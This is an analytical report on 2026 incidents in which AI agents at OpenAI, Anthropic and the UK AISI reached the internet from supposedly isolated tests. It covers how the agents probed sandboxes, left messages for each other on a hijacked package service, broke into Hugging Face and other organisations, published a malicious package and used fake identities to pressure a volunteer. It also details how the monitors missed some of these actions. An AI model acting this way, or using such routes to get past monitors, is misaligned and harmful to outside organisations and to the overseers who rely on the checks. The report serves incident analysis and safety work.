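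The probing was most common when a tool or internet connection that the agent expected was missing or broken. On 8 May, for example, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files stored online, but its environment blocked the internet. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. After trying for a long time, the agent tried and failed to get out through a service that supplied software to the sandboxes. Other agents later succeeded and began to leave each other messages there. OpenAI trained the main model behind the Hugging Face attack while both routes were open.

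The attack took place during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. Of its 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests. These unsolved tasks are 22 per cent of the benchmark but made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

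Some of the 198 tasks may be very hard rather than impossible. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) supports the general point, since it found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake. ExploitGym was a test, so these tasks didn't teach the model through rewards, but they gave it a reason to use what it had already learned. The METR investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, so it can't confirm OpenAI's account of where the model learned to look for ways to cheat.

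OpenAI found the rise in cheating only in retrospect. It had monitored chains of thought mainly in employees' use of coding agents, and less in research work such as training. The company has since extended this monitoring to reinforcement learning runs and is setting thresholds for when to contain a problem at once, when to correct it during the run and when to fix it before the next one. It also plans to use more reward models that penalise misaligned behaviour. It will need to keep the chain of thought hidden from these models to avoid repeating the mistake it found in GPT-5.4's training.

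### How much do faulty environments explain?

Both companies say faulty environments are only part of the cause. OpenAI also blames the model's persistence, the impossible tasks in the test, and the messages from other agents. The longer an agent worked on a task, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the message board.

The link to training is still fairly direct in OpenAI's case. The company rewarded probing, which became more common, and the model then did the same thing in a test. The rewards didn't necessarily cause the increase, because a model also becomes more capable during training and can find loopholes it would have missed before. Closing every loophole might not be enough either. In separate research, OpenAI found that its models from o3 onward increasingly reasoned about how they were being rewarded or graded during some training runs, across many kinds of environments.

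The evidence is weaker for Anthropic's test incidents. In August, the company suspected that imperfect training environments had contributed. In a later assessment, it identified two problems in the models: recklessness, and biased reasoning, in which a model explained away signs that it was attacking real systems. Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. The behaviour appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, so the environments probably weren't rewarding it directly.

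Faulty training environments could still explain Claude's recklessness. The model trained on 80 hackable environments was willing to do harm to finish a task, and the assessment's finding about biased reasoning doesn't count against this explanation. Faulty environments may well have made Claude more willing to press on, while something else led it to misread where it was.

Something missing from training can also matter as much as something wrong in it. When Claude models resorted to blackmail in certain tests, misdirected rewards were one of Anthropic's two main hypotheses. Anthropic now thinks the behaviour came largely from pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and that later training failed to discourage it. At the time, nearly all of Claude's alignment training was ordinary chat that included no tool use. The assessment of the test incidents also suggests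 that gaps in training matter, because adding more alignment environments reduced biased reasoning.

In a simulation of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had changed both its ordinary training environments and its alignment training, so it's unclear how much each change contributed to the drop. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to specific training runs. The clearest test of whether the suspect environments cause misbehaviour would be to train the same model with and without them, but training a frontier model twice is expensive.

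## How did safety tests come to harm outside organisations?

In four incidents between January and July 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The models were taking cybersecurity tests built by an outside firm, Irregular, and misjudged what environment they were in. The tests should have run without an internet connection. Neither Irregular nor Anthropic noticed anything until Anthropic reviewed its records in July.

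### Why these tests depend on isolation

Developers switch off some safeguards, such as classifiers, when they test for dangerous abilities. When Anthropic later ran its anti-hacking classifiers on the transcripts of three of the incidents, every classifier triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, which were still part of the instructions. With the classifiers on, a test would have ended almost at once and developers would have learned nothing about the model.

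Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that testing this way is safe only if the environment confines the model. The models still had their ordinary safety training, and they ran on computers with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data. That arrangement protected Anthropic and its customers, but not anyone else on the internet.

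The tests also encourage the behaviour that the isolation has to contain. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to find a hidden piece of information, the flag. Models do well by persisting and trying unexpected routes. Anthropic started with 40 such challenges in February 2025. By July 2026, it had 141,006 runs to review in which Claude could have reached the internet, enough for very rare behaviour to turn up several times.

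### Four incidents in tests that were supposed to be offline

In every prompt, Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, it did have access. Nobody had properly checked the connections before the tests began, and nobody was monitoring these runs as they happened. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. Each incident involved a further weakness in the set-up:

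| Model | Further weakness | Effect outside the test |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | The command for giving up didn't work | Gained control of a third party's system and read one person's personal information |
| Opus 4.7 | The fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company | Copied user data and deleted a user account |
| Mythos 5 | The exercise referred to a real public software library | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database |
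| Internal research model | The target machine shut down after 24 hours | Broke into one outside company's systems |

Two of these models could no longer complete their tasks. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a target that shut down after 24 hours would disappear before the longest ones ended. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's testing software prevented it from doing so, and it tried to give up seven more times.

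A working way to end the task might have prevented at least one of the incidents. Anthropic reran the internal research model from the point where it discovered that its target was gone, but gave it a command for ending the task and promised no penalty for using it. The model gave up within four turns every time. When Anthropic started the reruns from a later point, where the model was already questioning whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40 per cent of them.

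Anthropic began looking for such cases only after OpenAI (2026) disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. It started its review and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, and had identified three incidents by 24 July. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, and was still trying to reach one of the organisations when it published its account on 30 July.

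Publication came quickly, a week after the first search, but the earliest of these three incidents dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed the intrusions, so nobody outside was likely to report them.

Anthropic's routine checks were unlikely to find the incidents either. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The three incidents involved 6 runs out of 141,006. A random 1 per cent sample would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including any of the six, and a 10 per cent sample about a 47 per cent chance.

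### What the first review got wrong

Anthropic had relied on AI agents to find the transcripts worth examining, but the agents missed some runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while assembling records for METR's outside review. The runs contained the fourth incident, which happened in January and involved the early Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including those from training runs and evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, about 2 per cent, that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

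The wider scan makes it much less likely that there was another large break-in. It found the four known incidents again, but this is a modest test, because a scan that caught only 70 per cent of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time. The staff who designed the scan also knew what those four incidents looked like.

The first review's explanation of the incidents proved less reliable than its list of them. In July, Anthropic called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Claude had repeatedly described the internet as simulated in its chain of thought, and Anthropic took this to be what the model believed. By the end of August, Anthropic was blaming both its security practices and the models. In September, it concluded that Claude had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and conceded that it should not have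 made such strong claims based only on the model's own statements.

The new view rests mostly on experiments with Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the original run, on its own, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces likely to come from real systems, while the model in the original run had clearly done so for only about 1 per cent. Mythos 5 could evidently recognise a real system but rarely did so during the task.

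Anthropic also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, adding evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of reruns, up from 11 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45 per cent of reruns. Only an explicit statement that a server was on the public internet reliably stopped it from publishing the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22 per cent of reruns. If an honest mistake about the environment fully explained the model's behaviour, the added evidence should have changed that behaviour more.

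Opus 4.7 made a different error. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. In the reruns, it questioned whether it had permission only 1.5 per cent of the time, but when Anthropic asked who had given it permission, it always conceded that nobody had.

In July, Anthropic saw a hopeful sign about newer models in one run, in which the internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it realised that its target was real. But that run was fortunate, as the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time when Anthropic reran it from that point. It might have stopped later, since a long run offers many chances to stop.

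The assessment also found that one of Anthropic's decisions probably made Mythos 5 worse. Anthropic had trained two versions of the model, only one of which included early environments for teaching appropriate limits. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it much more usable. The company is now reasonably confident that leaving the environments out was a mistake.

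These findings are consistent with the July explanation. Anthropic still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been offline, as intended. But taking the tests offline would have left the company with a model willing to attack real systems, which its pre-release tests had not revealed. Those tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no solution within its limits.

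Some of these errors came from disclosing quickly, which Anthropic was right to do. It could safely have published the dates and the systems affected within a week and left open what the models believed. Even the September assessment needed corrections. Anthropic had written that the malicious package was online for about 90 minutes, when it was less than an hour, and that the internal research model had entered several neighbouring systems, when it had entered only one.

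### Would monitoring have stopped the models?

Anthropic replayed the first three incidents to its monitors. The live monitors it built after the incidents, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. This result is good but expected, because Anthropic designed these monitors to catch models that probe a sandbox or unexpectedly reach the internet.

Two safeguards from Anthropic's public products provide a less tailored test. The classifiers against hacking would have blocked all three incidents, but they can't be used to protect a hacking test because they would block the test too. The other safeguard, Claude Code's "auto mode" classifier, is meant to stop an agent from taking dangerous actions its user didn't intend. It would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the internal research model's.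 Anthropic suspects that the internal model's case looked too much like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which the classifier's instructions allowed.

The new offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that worries Anthropic most. It flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. The monitor flagged about 50 per cent when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results.

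The offline monitor caught the internal research model only because the model wrote in its reasoning that it had caused harm. Its actions alone looked innocent, so hiding the reasoning from every monitor would let cases like this through. Using one monitor that reads the reasoning and another that doesn't would cover both this case and those where hiding the reasoning helps, though the two together would produce more false alarms.

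An offline monitor also works too late to prevent this kind of harm. The library's own security checks removed the malicious package less than an hour after it went online, but 15 systems had already run it by then. A live monitor can stop a run before it causes harm, but it sometimes ends legitimate runs too.

### A test that was online on purpose

Two days after Anthropic stopped its own tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began a cybersecurity evaluation in which it gave models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also had the developers' classifiers turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, which covered seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

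In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but admitted that several cases came close and that avoiding harm in them depended on people being vigilant.

The activity began on 25 July. AISI had no monitor for the evaluation itself, and its general security monitoring first detected unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July. Staff ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. As with the stolen key at Anthropic, detection was slow although the response was fast.

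Anthropic learned on 24 July that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems in another test. AISI's report mentions no warning before AISI began its own evaluation the next day. Even a provisional warning might have led AISI to restrict the model's internet access or watch the runs more closely.

The incident had several causes. In some runs, a badly configured prompt left the agent believing that it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its limits. AISI's technical report lists five possible contributing factors, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. One is that nobody had told the agents what they must not do on the internet. According to OpenAI (2026), however, the prompt did identify the networks that the agents could attack and name several systems that were off limits. AISI also found that agents misbehaved even when they had all the instructions they needed, so a better prompt would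 not have prevented all the misbehaviour.

AISI acknowledges that it once considered open internet access an acceptable risk and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic and Irregular had meant to keep their tests offline but failed. Checking the connection would have revealed their mistake, but not AISI's, because AISI had allowed internet access deliberately.

Unsanctioned actions occurred in a far higher proportion of runs at AISI than in Anthropic's review. If nine of AISI's ten such runs used Mythos 5 and one used GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 21 per cent and 3 per cent respectively, compared with about 1 run in 23,500 in Anthropic's first review. The comparison is rough because AISI also counted milder actions and its runs weren't independent. When runs share the open internet, misbehaviour in one can make misbehaviour in later ones more likely. One agent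 left accounts and messages online that later agents found and used, and GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login token left by another company's model.

### One evaluator, four developers

Irregular tests models for several of the largest developers, so the fault in its test environment affected others besides Anthropic. On 29 July, Irregular notified OpenAI of an incident that closely resembled the one with Opus 4.7. A fictional target shared its name with a real website, and an OpenAI model that was supposed to be offline broke into the site. Meta also learned of its case from Irregular. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’ that led to Meta* (2026) reports that an Irregular spokesperson told the BBC it was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue".

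Google was the last of the four developers to disclose its case. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular had notified all four in late July. The public therefore learned of a single fault in stages, as if it were several unrelated faults.

Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports that Irregular employs about 35 people. Using such a firm makes sense for developers because few people have the skills to build these tests, and Anthropic values the variety and independence that outside evaluators bring. But a fault in a shared test can affect every client at once. Each developer may also assume that the evaluator, or another client, has checked that the test is isolated.

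The shared evaluator also helped once someone found the fault. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. Developers with separate evaluators might have taken much longer to look for similar problems. Whether a shared evaluator is safer than several separate ones depends heavily on how often someone checks its work and how quickly the findings reach its other clients.

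Irregular's own explanation gives little detail. In August, its post *Addressing Recent Incidents* outlined the firm's findings, the measures it had taken and a plan for a white paper on running such tests securely. A critic quoted by The Record complained that nothing in the post was "falsifiable by an outside reader". According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), the firm emphasised that no model had escaped from a sandbox and that no issues remained open. Irregular was still carrying out its audit at the time, so it could only have meant that no known issues remained open.

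Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, later blamed human error and time pressure. He said staff had not set up the isolation as intended and that the firm fixed the problem the same day. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* notes that he has disclosed few technical details.

The failure to check is harder to excuse because the problem was easy to fix. In the January incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 reached the internet by the same route that the internal research model used later, so the route had been open for about six months before Anthropic reported it. It may also have affected test results, since a model in a supposedly sealed exercise could have looked up help online or wasted hours on the wrong target.

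### The new rules for evaluators

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after the incidents. It resumed them by the end of August, having asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Anthropic follows the same practices itself:

- **Verified isolation.** Tests run in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model. The evaluator checks this before every evaluation, partly by having the model try to escape under close human supervision.
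- **Solvable tasks.** The evaluator confirms that the model can complete the exercise without leaving its limits.
- **Stated scope.** Every prompt sets out the permitted targets, actions and networks.
- **Real-time monitoring.** A monitor that knows the scope follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If a run goes outside the scope, it alerts a person and ends the run.

Verified isolation would have helped most in Anthropic's four incidents, since all of them depended on the open connection. Having the model attack its own sandbox also tests for unknown flaws, which a review of the settings could miss.

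Evaluators need to keep checking that a task is solvable while it runs. The two tasks that became impossible in Anthropic's incidents probably both looked solvable at the start, but then one target shut down on schedule and a model disabled the other. Evaluators could add an alarm for when a target goes offline and a tested command that lets the model give up. The internal research model readily used such a command when it had one.

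Anthropic wants evaluators to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model that it has no access. An instruction still applies if someone has left the connection open, whereas a model that was told it had no access has a reason to treat everything it finds online as part of the exercise.

Instructions help, but their effect weakens as the model takes more turns. When Anthropic added a reminder of the task's scope immediately before Mythos 5's next action, the model stopped 90 per cent of the time. With three of its own turns in between, it stopped only 40 per cent of the time. The full run had nearly 1,900 actions, so a rule stated once at the beginning could be far back by the time it mattered. An evaluator could repeat the limits at intervals, but would still need to physically block the connection.

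The rules also work only if they are enforced. An evaluator under time pressure could skip a check it has promised to make, and Lahav partly attributes the original error to time pressure. Developers could ask for the results of each isolation check before handing over a model, or test the connection themselves.

AISI has adopted similar measures. It is extending the fine-grained network controls from its other evaluations to its cybersecurity tests, and adding live monitoring and further checks that tasks are solvable. Staff must now justify internet access each time, when previously it was the default. OpenAI announced a review of how it agrees on scope, monitoring and stopping conditions with outside testers, and said it would bring together government institutes, evaluators and other developers to work on shared practices.

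### What is lost when a test is sealed?

In a statement quoted by CyberScoop, Irregular argues that controlled internet access is "at times critical for realistic evaluations". Real attackers look things up, download tools and adapt to what they find. A model that can't do these things during a test may appear less capable than it would be in a criminal's hands, and the developer may then release it with weaker safeguards than it needs. An unrealistic test could therefore lead to much more harm than one badly contained exercise.

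This argument supports giving models more resources, but not always access to the open internet. AISI had switched on internet access so that agents could download tools, but evaluators can put many of those tools inside the sandbox or allow connections only to approved sites. The model might still need a tool that nobody thought to provide. For most tests of ability, that seems a smaller loss than exposing organisations to harm when they never agreed to take part.

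Sealing a test makes its results less useful when the aim is to learn how a model behaves. In Anthropic's simulated capture-the-flag exercises, the model took severely harmful actions only in runs where it had decided that at least part of the situation was fake. It was right, so the results can't show what it would do if it thought the people and systems were real. AISI's incident provided evidence about models acting on the real internet, including an attempt to deceive a real person, although AISI can't tell how far the agent understood that it was dealing with the real world.

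The rule about solvable tasks creates a similar difficulty, because impossible tasks seem to bring out reckless behaviour and a developer that avoids them may never see it. Anthropic now requires solvable tasks in outside cybersecurity tests but has added impossible ones to its own tests of behaviour, where another AI system simulates the internet. This division is sensible as long as the simulation is convincing. Anthropic warns that the model being tested may recognise its simulations, for example when messages supposedly from people read as though an AI wrote them.

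Frequent reminders of a test's limits can also make a model look more careful than it would be with a customer who doesn't give them. An evaluator could measure the difference by running the same exercise with and without the reminders in a sealed environment.

Anthropic's rules allow tests that need the internet. For those, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its permitted scope. The blocking monitors would be the natural tool for this, but the published evidence for them comes from replaying three known incidents. Before relying on them in a live test, an evaluator would want to know how they perform on misbehaviour their designers hadn't already seen.

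## What happens when a warning is seen and the work continues?

A working monitor does little good if the people who read its alerts let the run continue. OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble three times in the seven weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Each time, the work either continued or restarted within days.

The main sources for these decisions are OpenAI's technical report on the incident and a shorter account it published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In both, OpenAI describes the actions of its own staff. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their review left out all three warnings.

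### Three warnings

The warnings all concerned the service that supplied software packages to OpenAI's sandboxes. By 26 May, agents in training had turned this service into a message board and a route to the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some cases of forbidden internet access.

OpenAI has not said which team this was, whom it told, or whether it could have stopped a training run. Training continued, and at about the same time agents created a repository on Hugging Face using login tokens that users of the site had left exposed. OpenAI has no evidence linking this episode to the July attack, but agents were already acting on an outside company's systems without permission.

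The second warning came on 27 June, when a security tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, the hacking test, and found that agents were using the package service to post messages to each other and to reach other parts of the network. This diagnosis, made two weeks before the attack, was largely correct, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

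OpenAI gives no reason for this advice and doesn't say who received it. A responder might have thought the scanning was part of the hacking exercise. That wouldn't explain ignoring the message board, because the agents were supposed to be working separately.

Late on 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents brought the package service down. An alert followed on 5 July, and this time the responders treated the problem as serious. They found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had gained full control of the service. They took the service offline the same day and revoked the agents' credentials. Over the next day they blocked the route the agents had used and brought a rebuilt service online. They informed the software's developer on 6 July.

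The responders could shut down a shared service within hours. But according to OpenAI, the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders in charge of the response. OpenAI's on-call staff had identified the message board eight days earlier.

### The restart on 7 July

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July and hasn't named the person who approved this. Rebuilding the service had wiped the message board as a side effect, but the leaders didn't know to watch for a new one. The agents could still reach a package service that was connected to the internet, and OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors still weren't running on these tests.

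The agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July, within about a day of the restart. By that afternoon they had a new message board. The technical report lists three failed attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service, but it doesn't say whether anyone noticed them before the tests resumed.

The restart is harder to defend than the advice of 27 June. Whoever is on call may decide in a hurry to let a run continue, but before restarting one, there is time to ask what the agents had been doing and why. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) recommends that companies isolate an agent that tries to get around controls and investigate before restoring its access. OpenAI had investigated how the agents took over the service, but its leaders had not understood how they were working together.

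### How OpenAI found out

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories without anyone at OpenAI knowing. Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. Hugging Face had attributed the attack to an AI agent. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had rebuilt a service that its own agents had taken over, yet nobody at the company seems to have connected the two events.

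The alert that finally led to the discovery came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned unusual use of credentials linked to the package service. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later, which OpenAI describes as "shortly after" it investigated the alert. During those hours, the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* points out that they also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

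On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. They contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and had found one of OpenAI's server names in its own investigation. OpenAI published its first account on 21 July.

That was fast, but shutting down the models took longer. To stop a model completely, a company has to know everywhere it is running. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had stopped all work involving the research model's family, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the main model behind the attack. On 29 July it shut down one more version that was still running.

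### Was the danger clear only in hindsight?

In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In the shorter account, released the same day, it writes "should have" instead and admits that weaknesses in how staff responded to and escalated warnings contributed to the incident.

It is reasonable to argue that the importance of the first warning was clear only in hindsight. In May, an agent leaving notes for other agents might have seemed merely odd, and no group of AI agents was known to have attacked a company on its own initiative. The published record supports only the claim that one team had seen some forbidden internet access, although The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI "knew" in late May that its models were exploiting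 a flaw to get online.

The excuse that the risk was clear only in hindsight is weaker for June, when responders knew that agents were moving through the network, and very weak for July. Jake Williams, a security expert quoted by IANS, calls the failure "nothing short of negligence". He argues that once OpenAI knew its agents were exploiting the package service, it should have added monitoring to catch the next attempt. OpenAI could have seen the need for this without predicting an attack on Hugging Face, simply by assuming that agents that had broken into a service once might try again.

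In OpenAI's defence, its staff closed the route they knew about, and the agents then used a flaw nobody had known about. But additional monitoring is meant for exactly that situation, and OpenAI was already using suitable monitors elsewhere. Unlike a classifier, a monitor that only sends alerts wouldn't have interfered with a hacking test.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is probably true, but the company had used its investigation to make them better at detecting this sort of behaviour, so the version available in early July might have done worse. An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and nobody acted on the warning on 27 June.

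### Other explanations

Staff seem to have handled the alerts as ordinary security events. In an ordinary intrusion, the attacker comes from outside, so responders close the entry point, replace the credentials and rebuild the damaged system. OpenAI did all of this on 5 and 6 July. But the intruders were its own agents, and two days later it gave agents like them the same kind of test. The company now acknowledges that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the traditional categories of safety and security incidents. This explanation fits the record better than the others available because it accounts for why OpenAI repaired the system competently but was careless in resuming the tests.

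Separation between teams also played a part. The team that saw the message board in May may not have included anyone responsible for security incidents, and a specialist in model training may see such behaviour as a research problem. This explains the response to the first warning better than the response to the second. The people who found the message board on 27 June were incident responders, but the leaders of the next response still didn't know about the board. Merging teams would not be enough if the findings from one alert don't reach the people who handle the next.

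Unclear authority is a less convincing explanation for the failure to stop. Responders shut down the package service on 5 July and ended the tests on 19 July, so somebody on duty was able to act. The published account describes a judgment on 27 June that stopping was unnecessary, and gives no sign that anyone wanted to stop the run but lacked permission. Unclear authority may have mattered more for the restart. OpenAI later promised clearer rules about who can approve one, which suggests the earlier rules were vague.

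Staff may also have felt pressure to continue, but there is little evidence either way. OpenAI says its later controls slowed research and came at significant cost, so stopping was clearly expensive. It has not published messages or notes from the people who made the decisions. The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises the technical report for leaving out employees' reasoning. Without that reasoning, outsiders can't tell whether the on-call staff on 27 June misjudged the danger, feared disrupting an important test, or had too many alerts to deal with.

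OpenAI's post of 21 July credited its security team with discovering the activity internally and did not mention the earlier warnings. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins called the post "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that two days after the post appeared, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating.

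Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for "radical transparency" and the release of the attack's details, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The August report met part of that request with a detailed timeline of what the agents did, but it contains much less about what the staff were thinking.

### The 30-minute rule

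OpenAI's most concrete correction is a deadline for deciding whether to pause. Its chain-of-thought monitors now feed a system that is meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity coming to light. For the most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff at any hour, and they can end the experiment. If they can't prove the alert false within 30 minutes of being paged, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

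The notification and the decision can each take up to 30 minutes, so an agent can keep working for about an hour after the monitor finds a problem. Stopping the agents within an hour would still have prevented most of the damage in July. Jeff Brown, another expert quoted by IANS, notes that they took almost 13 hours to get from a single Hugging Face server to administrator access across several groups of machines.

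The new rule's main effect is that staff need a sufficient reason to let a run continue. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it.

Pausing a run after an alert makes sense when the pause does little harm compared with the harm it might prevent. If a pause causes harm *C*, ignoring a real problem causes harm *L*, and the chance that an alert is real is *p*, then pausing causes less harm on average whenever *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If ignoring a real problem is 200 times as harmful as a pause, staff should pause even when only 1 alert in 100 is real, and let the run continue only when the chance is below 1 in 200.

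Frequent false alarms could teach staff to dismiss alerts. If a monitor wrongly raises a severe alert in 1 of every 10,000 runs, a company with 100,000 runs a week would face about ten false alarms a week, each with a half-hour deadline. Tired responders might call alerts false to keep the work moving, much as Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed correct flags on training environments. OpenAI could guard against this by having someone else check a sample of the dismissed alerts later.

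It's also unclear whether the rule would have stopped the run on 27 June. The responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so they couldn't have called the alert false. But the rule applies only to the most severe alerts from the chain-of-thought monitors, and this alert came from a conventional security tool that had flagged a network scan. Unless OpenAI also ranks such alerts as severe, the same advice could be given again.

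### Other changes to incident response

In August, OpenAI was still working out how to rank alerts. It is adding a protocol for misbehaviour by models to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The protocol will set out which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. It will also name the teams that must respond and specify who can pause a run, isolate a system, notify affected outsiders or approve a restart.

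These changes address the gaps of May and July fairly directly. A rule requiring staff to escalate unauthorised coordination would probably have brought the message board to the incident leaders' attention in May, if the team had followed it. A named person who approves restarts would at least have had to ask what the agents had been doing. Both changes make it more likely that someone will make a judgement, though neither guarantees that it will be a good one.

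OpenAI also widened its monitoring. By late August, it required chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For GPT-6 Astra-class models, the requirement extends to all tool use.

Some of the plan was unfinished when OpenAI announced it. The technical report lists company-wide tools for finding and halting evaluations under "Changes made", but describes them as still in development. The system for automatically ending an evaluation when nobody responds to a page was also still in development. Until those were ready, the 30-minute rule depended on people noticing the alert, agreeing on what it meant and finding a way to stop the run.

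### The August pause

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold, while smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI stressed that it had not paused all research or training.

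The company used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them to find weaknesses, and move staff to security and alignment. On 26 August, it was still holding the largest run until it had more evidence that the model was behaving well and the safeguards worked.

The August restart was more cautious than the one on 7 July, which had followed a repair to one service. This time, OpenAI asked whether the wider research environment was safe and whether the models were fit for more training. But it made the decision itself and did not specify in advance a test result that would have prevented the restart.

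### The September incident

On 20 September, an agent in a training run reached the internet again, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, which draws on OpenAI's report. The agent's task was to find information about a person who had published a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network controls and began asking a public chatbot questions. After a successful test question, it sent 18 more.

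The harm was slight, and the detection worked well. OpenAI learned of the problem in minutes, compared with a week in July.

OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, which caused confusion about whether it should have. Staff ended it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert, five times as long as the 30-minute rule allows. The case closely matches OpenAI's own example of a severe alert.

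| Warning | Immediate response | Time until OpenAI stopped the activity |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: message board and internet access | None known | Did not stop it |
| 27 June: network scan | Staff advised against stopping | 8 days, when the service went offline |
| 5 July: compromised package service | Responders took the service offline | Same day, but tests resumed after 2 days |
| 19 July: unusual use of credentials | Responders investigated | Began after about 5.5 hours |
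| 20 September: agent reached a chatbot | A reviewer investigated within minutes | About 2.5 hours after acknowledgement |

Responses got faster, but the September case shows how an automatic safeguard can slow people down. If staff believe that a dangerous run will stop by itself, they may take the fact that it is still running as a sign that it isn't dangerous. It would be better for staff to stop a run manually whenever the automatic stop seems to have failed, and decide later whether it should have triggered.

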